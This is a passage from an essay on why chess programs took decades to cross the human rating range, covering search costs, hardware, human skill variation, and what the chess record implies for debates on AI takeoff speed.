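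*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses the number of these tests as a measure of research effort. It compares that number with Stockfish's rating gains, converted into the extra computing that would have had the same effect. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, gives the result as 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This means that if testing grew by 10 per cent a year, the program's efficiency would in the long run grow by about 8 per cent a year. Each test consists of thousands of computer games, so much of the software progress in this calculation itself depended on computing power. Epoch AI suggests that hardware and software may have improved at similar rates in many fields because faster machines let researchers explore more complex ideas.

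Programmers could have found the largest improvements much earlier. A few dozen games are enough to detect a gain of 100 points, and neither null-move pruning nor late move reductions needed a new kind of computer. But few ideas are worth that much alone. Hyatt tested Crafty with and without its best-known techniques and had not found one that was worth 100 points, although this method undervalues techniques whose effects overlap. Late move reductions would also have looked less impressive on a slow machine, because they save the most in deep searches. A program from the future could therefore have beaten a champion in about the mid-1980s at the earliest, but programmers who had to discover the same techniques on the computers of the time would have needed longer.

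## Why crossing the human range took so long

Even with better software, computers could not have finished crossing the human range until about the mid-1980s, nearly thirty years after the first complete chess programs.

How long the climb took depended on how far programs had to go and how fast they gained rating points. On Hans Moravec's chart, they rose from 800 to 2700. By the Elo formula, that 1,900-point gap gives the stronger player odds of 10^(1900/400), or about 56,000 to 1. A champion who played a beginner ten times a day could expect to give up one game point, meaning one loss or two draws, about every 15 years.

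Beginners are also near the bottom of the scale. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that in most tasks human performance extends down to the worst possible. A chess program can play worse than a beginner, as Shannon's random-move procedure shows, but programs that searched and counted material started above most of that range. Programs therefore spent almost their whole history before 2005 inside the human range.

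The champion's odds of winning are so high partly because small advantages add up over the many moves of a chess game, so the odds don't measure how hard it is to build a stronger player. If the champion's advantage grew evenly over 40 moves, it would multiply the odds by only about 1.3 per move.

### Why people differ so much

The brains of the best and worst chess players have nearly the same design. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) thinks it is tempting but wrong to infer from this that AI should pass from the worst players' level to the best almost at once. The inference still raises the question of what separates a champion from a beginner.

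Differences in practice account for much of the width of the human range. Campitelli (2015), in *Answering research questions without calculating the mean*, gives averages of about 3,200 hours of practice for players rated below 2000, 5,700 for experts and 10,500 for masters. Some players became masters after 730 hours of individual practice and others needed 16,000, while several put in more than 20,000 without becoming masters. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* reports that practice explained 18 per cent of the variation in ratings among 90 members of a Buenos Aires club. That figure probably understates the importance of practice over the full range, because everyone in the survey already belonged to a chess club. Other factors clearly matter at the top. Gobet and Ereku (2014), in *Checkmate to deliberate practice*, point out that Magnus Carlsen dominated rivals who had on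 average at least 6.6 more years of practice.

Practice seems to improve what players recognise more than how far they look ahead. *Cortical thickness and functional connectivity changes in Chinese chess experts* describes experiments by Adriaan de Groot in which grandmasters and weaker experts both looked about 3.5 moves ahead, but the grandmasters understood the position at once and concentrated on promising lines. *A Study on the Correlation between Intelligence and Body Schema in Children* repeats an estimate that a grandmaster knows more than 100,000 patterns. Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 features after specialists had worked on it for years. Early programmers had no practical way to give a machine a grandmaster's store of patterns, so they had to compensate with search.

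Grace suggests that harmful mutations may also contribute to the variation in human ability. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them. If many affect thinking, people will differ noticeably in ability however hard it is to improve the brain's design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. Someone could fix one of these in an afternoon, but an inventor whose first home-made car is equally slow might be two centuries from building a fast one. Similarly, a weak player's brain already has nearly all the design of a champion's, unlike a weak program.

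Recent genetic studies support part of this. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, studied about 6,500 British children and found that those with a larger number of rare damaging variants tended to have lower IQs. But they cite an estimate that rare variants in protein-coding genes explain only 1 per cent of the variation in adults' cognitive performance, whereas twin studies attribute about 60 per cent to genes of all kinds. Other harmful mutations may explain some more of the variation. The connection with chess is weaker still, because playing strength depends on more than general ability.

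Grace's main point holds even if mutations matter little in chess. The similarity of human brains is a poor reason to expect a quick crossing, because the differences between people may have nothing to do with how hard it is to design a mind. This point does not explain why the crossing took forty years instead of ten or a hundred.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who discussed Grace's work on his blog, Slate Star Codex, thought mutations left too much unexplained. He suggested that most brains play chess through machinery built for other purposes. In his analogy, a girl has a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, but it performs only a couple of operations a second. On this account, a beginner working through moves one at a time is like the girl using her calculator, while a master,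 who sees patterns on the board as whole objects, uses far more of the brain's power.

Some experiments fit this idea. In *It Takes Two*, novices looked directly at the pieces more often than experts did when identifying them. *Beyond perceptual expertise* reports that chess positions activate many regions of experts' brains, though studies disagree about whether these include a region usually associated with faces. But other well-practised skills might produce similar results. Alexander also had a doubt, because driving relies on vision and movement, which brains evolved to handle, yet when he wrote, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

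### Moravec's 3 per cent

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, thought chess programs had to wait for computers to approach the power of the brain. He started with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

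Hans Moravec estimated that Deep Blue's chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, or 3 per cent of the computing power he estimated for the human brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, could apply his brain to chess with 3 per cent efficiency, and he took their match as support for that estimate of the brain.

Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and 0.3 per cent or 30 per cent might have seemed just as plausible. An earlier calculation, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and put the brain's computing power ten times lower. By that estimate, Deep Blue would have had 30 per cent of the brain's computing power.

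Later software is a bigger problem for the argument. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 played at about Deep Blue's level on a 528 MHz phone. If the phone ran one instruction per cycle, it had about 0.0005 per cent of the brain's power by Moravec's estimate. The computing power needed to play like a champion had fallen by a factor of more than 5,000 in twelve years. Deep Blue's 3 per cent therefore reflects the programming of 1997 at least as much as Kasparov's brain.

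Moravec's figures help show how large an effect Alexander's explanation could have. Moravec put people's ability to do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second. Someone who played chess entirely by conscious calculation would use less than a hundred-trillionth of the brain's estimated power. Two people with almost the same brain could therefore differ greatly in how much of that power they use for chess.

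### Speed, money and people

Searching deeper takes exponentially more computation, which is enough to explain why programs took about forty years to cross the 1,900-point human range. At 77 points per doubling of speed, they needed about 25 doublings, which take 37 to 49 years if speed doubles every 18 months to two years. This estimate is rough because improvements to the programs also added points.

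One of Alexander's readers attributed the slow progress to the search method. Computers had improved exponentially, the reader wrote, but they were running an exponentially inefficient algorithm, while strong players use rules of thumb to discard most of the possible moves. Neural networks can play well without this search during a game. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of about 2630 for a language model trained on chess, and 2682 for the DeepMind network that plays without looking ahead. But DeepMind's network depended on a great deal of search beforehand, because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which nobody could have produced in 1970.

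Computer chess also started early, when computers were slow and improving slowly. By Moravec's estimate, computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. At the fastest of these rates, 25 doublings take 25 years. A field that started later would also have had faster machines from the beginning, and its first programs might have skipped the bottom of the range. But ratings did not follow the hardware trend closely, and they rose slightly more slowly in the 1980s than before.

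Progress was slow partly because a chess program's speed depended on the computers its team could get. Moravec says that AI researchers used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million ones in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their budgets fell about as fast as the price of computing, so a typical AI program had roughly 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Chess was the main visible exception, because its prestige attracted computer companies and designers of special hardware. A shortage of computing power therefore explains slow progress in other parts of AI better than it does in chess.

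The teams were small. Computer History Museum's *Deep Thought I circuit board* credits the machine to five Carnegie Mellon students, who started it with about $5,000. Computer History Museum's *IBM Deep Blue Team*, a photograph from about 1997, shows six people, including the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. IBM wanted to promote its image as a leader in computing, but chess machines had few other obvious uses. In *Deep thought*, a letter to The Spectator, Anantharaman, Browne and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, listed industry, the National Science Foundation and, to some degree, the Department of Defense as sources of support. They quoted Ken Thompson's joke that the only military use of his machine Belle was to be dropped on someone from an aeroplane, and denied that their own machine had any military value.

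More money for hardware would have brought the crossing forward by years, but the climb would still have been slow. A budget a hundred times as large buys at most a hundred times the speed, or 6.6 doublings. At 77 rating points per doubling, that is about 500 points, or roughly ten years of progress at the usual rate. The real gain would have been smaller, because machines with many processors waste much of their computing power.

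IBM's involvement provides a rough test of whether faster hardware sped up progress. Between 1990 and 1997 the speed of the team's machines doubled about eight times, compared with about four times in a typical seven-year period. If Deep Thought was rated about 2465 on the international scale and Deep Blue 2800, the rating rose by 48 points a year, no faster than the long-run average. Deep Blue played too few games to rule out a modest acceleration. Paying for more programmers might have helped more than buying faster machines, but nobody tried it on a large scale in those years.

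### Uneven skill

Programs with middling ratings played differently from people with similar ratings. Chess 4.5, for example, was better than most people at short tactics but much worse at long-term planning. An opponent who knew this, as David Levy did, could make the weakness hurt the program more than it would have in an average game.

Chess programs' uneven skill probably delayed the end of the climb more than the beginning, because weak players make too many tactical mistakes to exploit a program's poor planning. Fritz 3 had a performance rating above 2800 in five-minute games in 1994, but programs did not become consistently better than the best players at tournament speed until 2005–06. Uneven skill may explain much of that gap of about eleven years, though some of it would have existed anyway because extra time also helps people avoid ordinary blunders.

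Alexander considered uneven skill as a general explanation, but found it surprising that strengths and weaknesses so often average out within the human range. A reader replied that people only hold contests in which both sides have a chance, and don't, for example, race computers at compiling spreadsheets. Another pointed out that this explains why the contests are close, but not why they stay close for decades. The width of the human range and the choice of contests can both contribute, because a program takes longer to cross a wide range and is therefore more likely to be within it when someone organises a contest.

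General language models have almost the opposite weakness from Chess 4.5. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes models that rely on pattern recognition and reason about pawn structure and king safety. Yet the best model in ChessBench (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, was rated only 1149, on a scale that may not match FIDE's. Models sometimes lost track of the pieces and forfeited games with illegal moves. These forfeits kept their ratings low however well they judged other positions.

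The same unevenness appears outside chess. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about other tasks:

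| Explanation | Where it should apply | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential cost of search | Problems that programs solve by searching a tree | Programs that learn need far fewer doublings |
| Slow early computers | Fields that began in the 1950s and 1960s | Later starts bring shorter crossings |
| Small teams and budgets | Neglected fields | Progress speeds up when funding rises |
| Uneven skill | Tasks in which one weakness can spoil the result | Machines win first where their weakness matters least |
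| Training and stored patterns | Skills that take years to learn | People with equal, effective training differ less |
| Ill-suited brains | Tasks that evolution did not prepare people for | People differ less at seeing or walking |
| Harmful mutations | Most mental tasks | People differ widely even at natural tasks |

Other games provide some evidence, but not enough to choose between these explanations. AI Impacts estimates that checkers programs took about forty years to go from respectable amateur to world class, and Go programs about 25 years to cover most of the human range. Checkers programs started as early as chess programs and also relied on search, so comparing the two games does not separate the two causes. The quiz show Jeopardy! is a more useful comparison because it does not involve searching a game tree. Programs went from the lower end of champion level to beating the best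 player in two or three years, but AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range would have taken at least a decade. If so, search is not the only cause of slow crossings.

AlphaZero provides better evidence about chess itself. It crossed the whole human range within about four hours of training, so a gain of 1,900 points does not have to take decades. But it trained on chips that did not exist during the original climb, so it is unclear how much of the speedup came from the method and how much from the hardware. Researchers could separate the two by recording how much computation a learning program uses to reach each rating. If it needed only a few times as much to reach 2800 as to reach 800, the human range would be narrow for programs that learn, and the original climb would have been long more because of search methods and slow computers than because of the gap in skill between weak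 and strong players.

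## What the chess record has been taken to show about AI takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and researchers disagree about how long it would last. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, explains why the length matters. In a slow takeoff, people would see the change coming, so they could test AIs slightly below human level and governments would have time to act. In a fast one, lasting from a few hours to a few years, researchers would have to solve the safety problems beforehand, without trial and error.

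Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an influential reason to expect a fast takeoff. He argued that on an absolute scale of intelligence, the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, though people tend to picture the four spaced about evenly. In Alexander's illustration, an AI that reached the mouse's level in 2020 and the chimpanzee's in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

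### Chess as a counterexample

Alexander had found this argument convincing and repeated it in an introduction to superintelligence. He changed his mind about how well the evidence supported it after reading Katja Grace's work on the history of several fields, including chess. Chess programs took about half a century to get from one end of the human range to the other. If they had followed the pattern Yudkowsky described, they would have spent decades below the worst human players and then passed the best ones almost at once.

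One explanation for the long climb through the human range is that the range is wide and Yudkowsky's scale is wrong. Alexander imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level could then need about fifty more to pass Einstein's, even at a steady pace. But evolution covered the large distance from chimpanzee to human quickly, which suggests, alarmingly, that once a design works, making it much more intelligent might be as easy as adding more hydrogen to a hydrogen bomb. Alexander admitted that this idea did not fit chess programs, which took a lot of work to improve.

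Chess can test only part of Yudkowsky's claim. Mice and chimpanzees do not play chess, so the record offers no comparison between the human range and the gaps between species. It does show that people whose brains differ only slightly can differ so much in skill that machines took decades to cross the gap.

### Looking for sudden jumps

A slow climb through the human range can still include sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for such jumps in the Swedish rating list, as part of a wider study of sudden progress in technology. It took the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, assumed that ratings normally rose in a straight line, and measured each jump by how many years of normal progress it equalled.

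No single jump in the top chess program's rating was worth ten or more years of progress at the usual rate. Ratings rose by about 50 points a year, so a ten-year jump would have required a sudden gain of about 500 points. The largest jump, worth four years, came in 2008, when the rating list switched to a faster computer and Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. Two other lists also recorded large jumps at about that time without changing their hardware, so better software must account for some of the gain.

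AI Impacts took the ratings from Wikipedia without checking them. The series starts late, a year after Belle became a master, and covers only programs on standard computers, so it leaves out Deep Blue and AlphaZero, two of the most likely places to find a jump. Neither seems to have been ten years ahead. According to Kasparov, commercial programs caught up with Deep Blue within five years, and AlphaZero's 52-point lead over Stockfish 8 equaled about one year of normal progress.

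### Felten's argument

The record also shows ratings rising in a straight line while computers improved exponentially. In 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used this to argue against an intelligence explosion in a series of posts on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a still better machine, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

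Felten had argued in his previous post that intelligence could not grow faster than exponentially. He pointed out that exponential growth need not be dramatic, as with a savings account paying 1 per cent interest. He added that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold, at 60 per cent a year, without fundamentally changing human life. People value computing for what it helps them do, such as improving health, and each doubling of computing power brings a smaller benefit to those ends.

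Chess was Felten's example from AI. His graph of ratings since the 1980s was remarkably straight, although both computing capacity and the performance of algorithms had grown exponentially. He then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brought only linear growth in its ability to design other machines. If I is intelligence and k is a constant, this gives

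dI/dt = k log I

and intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, that is an increase of about 15 times, compared with ten times for growth in a straight line.

Felten left open whether designing machines has diminishing returns, calling it a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He found diminishing returns very plausible and concluded that the burden of proof is on people who predict an intelligence explosion.

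Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) had already described a similar possibility, an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose an AI puts w units of work into improving itself and gains log w. If it reinvests the gain, it gets log(w + log w), and so on. Starting from 1,000 units and using natural logarithms, the gain is 6.908, then 6.915, and it hardly changes after that. This scenario is more pessimistic about self-improvement than Felten's, because the AI's progress soon stops.

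### Testing the analogy

The straight line in Felten's graph depends partly on the rating scale, because a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

Measuring intelligence by odds instead of rating changes Felten's result, but not enough to produce an explosion. At 77 points per doubling of computing power, each doubling multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.56. The odds therefore grow as computing power raised to the power 0.64. If machine design followed the same rule, Felten's equation would become

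dI/dt = k I^0.64

and intelligence would grow roughly as T^2.8. It would increase about 600 times while T increased tenfold, which is much faster than Felten's 15 times but still slower than exponential growth. Exponential growth would need an exponent of 1, or about 120 points per doubling.

Felten regarded Elo as the natural measure of chess skill, and his next post explained in more detail how to measure intelligence in chess and other domains. The calculation above partly supports him, because the absence of an explosion here does not depend on the choice of scale.

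Another objection is that diminishing returns can still have large consequences. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern, notes that a human brain has 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. The returns to extra neurons probably diminished along the way, yet people came to dominate the planet. In chess, a slight advantage on each move adds up to almost certain victory. The essay gives the engine Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, an expected score of 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. These figures ignore draws and treat an engine rating as a human one, but the general point is sound. A program that matches the champion's rating and then gains 50 points a year will score about 95 per cent against the same player ten years later.

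This objection concerns the effects of growth more than its speed, so Felten could accept it and still be right that there will be no explosion. Yudkowsky used human evolution to challenge the assumption about speed. If each improvement in intelligence took exponentially more work, the later steps in human evolution should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. But getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though a longer analysis led him to roughly the same conclusion. The comparison is hard to turn into a growth rate, because nobody has a scale for measuring how much more intelligent each species was than the last.

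### Designing chess programs

Felten compared designing machines with playing chess, but the history of chess programs includes design work too. Epoch AI measured the returns to that work directly, putting the ratio of long-run growth in efficiency to growth in research effort at 0.83 for Stockfish. This ratio measures gains in terms of computing power instead of rating points, so it does not depend on Elo being the right measure of intelligence.

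These returns are far better than logarithmic. To see what they would imply for a program that did its own research, let E be its efficiency, R the research effort and r the return. A simple model that fits the definition of r is

growth rate of E = k × R / E^(1/r)

Each improvement makes the next one harder, so R has to keep growing to sustain the same growth rate. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that making it twice as efficient doubles the research it can do. R then rises in proportion to E, and the result depends on whether r is above or below 1:

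| Return to research | Relation to the Stockfish estimate | Growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | One standard error below | About T^2.1 |
| 0.83 | The estimate itself | About T^4.9 |
| 0.98 | One standard error above | About T^49 |
| 1.00 | Slightly over one standard error above | Exponential |
| 1.13 | Two standard errors above | Reaches infinity in a finite time |

(No real system could follow the last row for long, because it would run into physical limits.)

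Epoch AI's estimated return of 0.83 is below the threshold of 1, but its standard error of 0.15 is too large to rule out a return of 1. Even at 0.83, growth would be much faster than Felten's T log T. The same threshold matters in models of automated AI research, where the question is whether better software alone could keep speeding up its own development.

Stockfish has no such feedback, because a stronger version does not finish a 30-second test game any faster. More efficient AI would allow more automated researchers to run on the same chips, but their experiments would also need chips. If a shortage of chips for experiments slowed the work, research effort would rise more slowly than efficiency, and growth would be slower than in the table. The estimate also comes from only one program, and its rating gains are difficult to convert into computing power because the rating gain from doubling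 computing power varies so much with the level of play.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated takeoff with Paul Christiano, who expected a slow one. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

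Christiano argued that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly weaker one that is already very useful. He gave chess engines as one example of gradual improvement, and asked Yudkowsky whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump in the graph of engine strength. Yudkowsky guessed that the line would steepen a little for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for AlphaZero and its relatives. He had no strong opinion about the chess trend, though, and did not remember anyone saying that progress had risen above it. He also noted that DeepMind had been aiming more for a general method than for the strongest possible chess program.

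The ratings fit Christiano's view better. IBM's machines gained about 48 points a year between Deep Thought and Deep Blue, no more than the long-run average. Stockfish jumped 80 to 100 points when it adopted a neural network in 2020, but that equals only about two years of progress, and the figure comes from the project's own tests, which probably exaggerate the gain.

Progress was less smooth in Go, which DeepMind worked on before chess. By Christiano's account, Go programs had improved steadily from 1980 to 2015, by the equivalent of about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, which amounted to 16 years of progress at that rate in about five years. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated self-play ratings, Christiano estimated that the system was about ten years ahead of schedule. In chess, a lead of that size would have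 met AI Impacts' standard for a major jump.

Christiano attributed the difference to how much effort each game had received. Go programs had mostly been small projects, sometimes the work of one programmer, until a large company put a team and far more computing power into Go. Chess had attracted serious effort for decades, so fewer easy improvements remained. He expected general AI to resemble chess in this respect, because companies would invest heavily in it long before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

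One of Alexander's readers, a strong player of both games, had suggested a different reason. Chess programs could judge most positions well enough by counting pieces, so their main limit was how far they could look ahead, which improved steadily with hardware. In Go, a few misplaced stones can lose a player a quarter of the board forty moves later, so programs needed better ways to judge a position, and these can be discovered suddenly. Both explanations could be right, since a well-funded team is more likely to find a new method.

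Yudkowsky doubted that heavy investment guarantees smooth progress. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic bomb came from small parts of much larger fields, and total spending on transport or weapons would not have predicted either. He also suspected that people who like smooth graphs choose their measures after the fact. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made the same complaint about Go, saying that someone inside DeepMind could perhaps have drawn a continuous curve of its progress over four years, but people outside saw a sudden leap.

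This complaint applies less to chess. Players were using Elo ratings long before anyone debated takeoff, and the Swedish list began in 1984, so nobody chose either one to make AI progress look smooth. The choice of chess as the comparison is easier to question. Astral Codex Ten describes an exchange of analogies in which Christiano offered chess engines, computers and ships, and Yudkowsky offered nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and AlphaGo.

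### What each side has to assume

Using chess as evidence for a slow takeoff assumes that the effects of AI will rise as smoothly as its ability. In chess they roughly do, because a program rated 2700 is nearly as useful an opponent as one rated 2800. Alexander gives a hypothetical counterexample, an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, the only result is a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same growth rate, society changes completely.

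The slow side must also assume that AI's contribution to its own development will grow gradually. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a small change can have a large effect in a system that feeds on its own output. His 2013 report describes the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each time Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out a little further, the number of neutrons rose and levelled off. After one more pull, it kept rising and doubled every two minutes. Fermi had predicted this from his understanding of uranium, from which he could learn more than from the earlier readings alone. For most of the history of computer chess, people designed the programs and better play did not speed up their work, so the chess record resembles those earlier readings.

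Someone can accept that progress in chess was smooth and still expect a fast takeoff. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, another conversation from the same series, Carl Shulman agreed with Christiano that progress in games had been fairly continuous, with software never making ten years of progress in a single year. But he expected broadly human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, because AI would by then be doing the research.

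People who expect a fast takeoff can also point to AlphaZero, which crossed the human range in four hours and is the nearest thing in chess to a machine improving itself. Christiano agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at chess. But this argument assumes that an AI could judge its own research almost as easily and reliably as AlphaZero could judge a game. The rules of chess gave AlphaZero the exact result of every game it played, while a new idea in AI research may take a long and expensive experiment to test, and the result may still be unclear.
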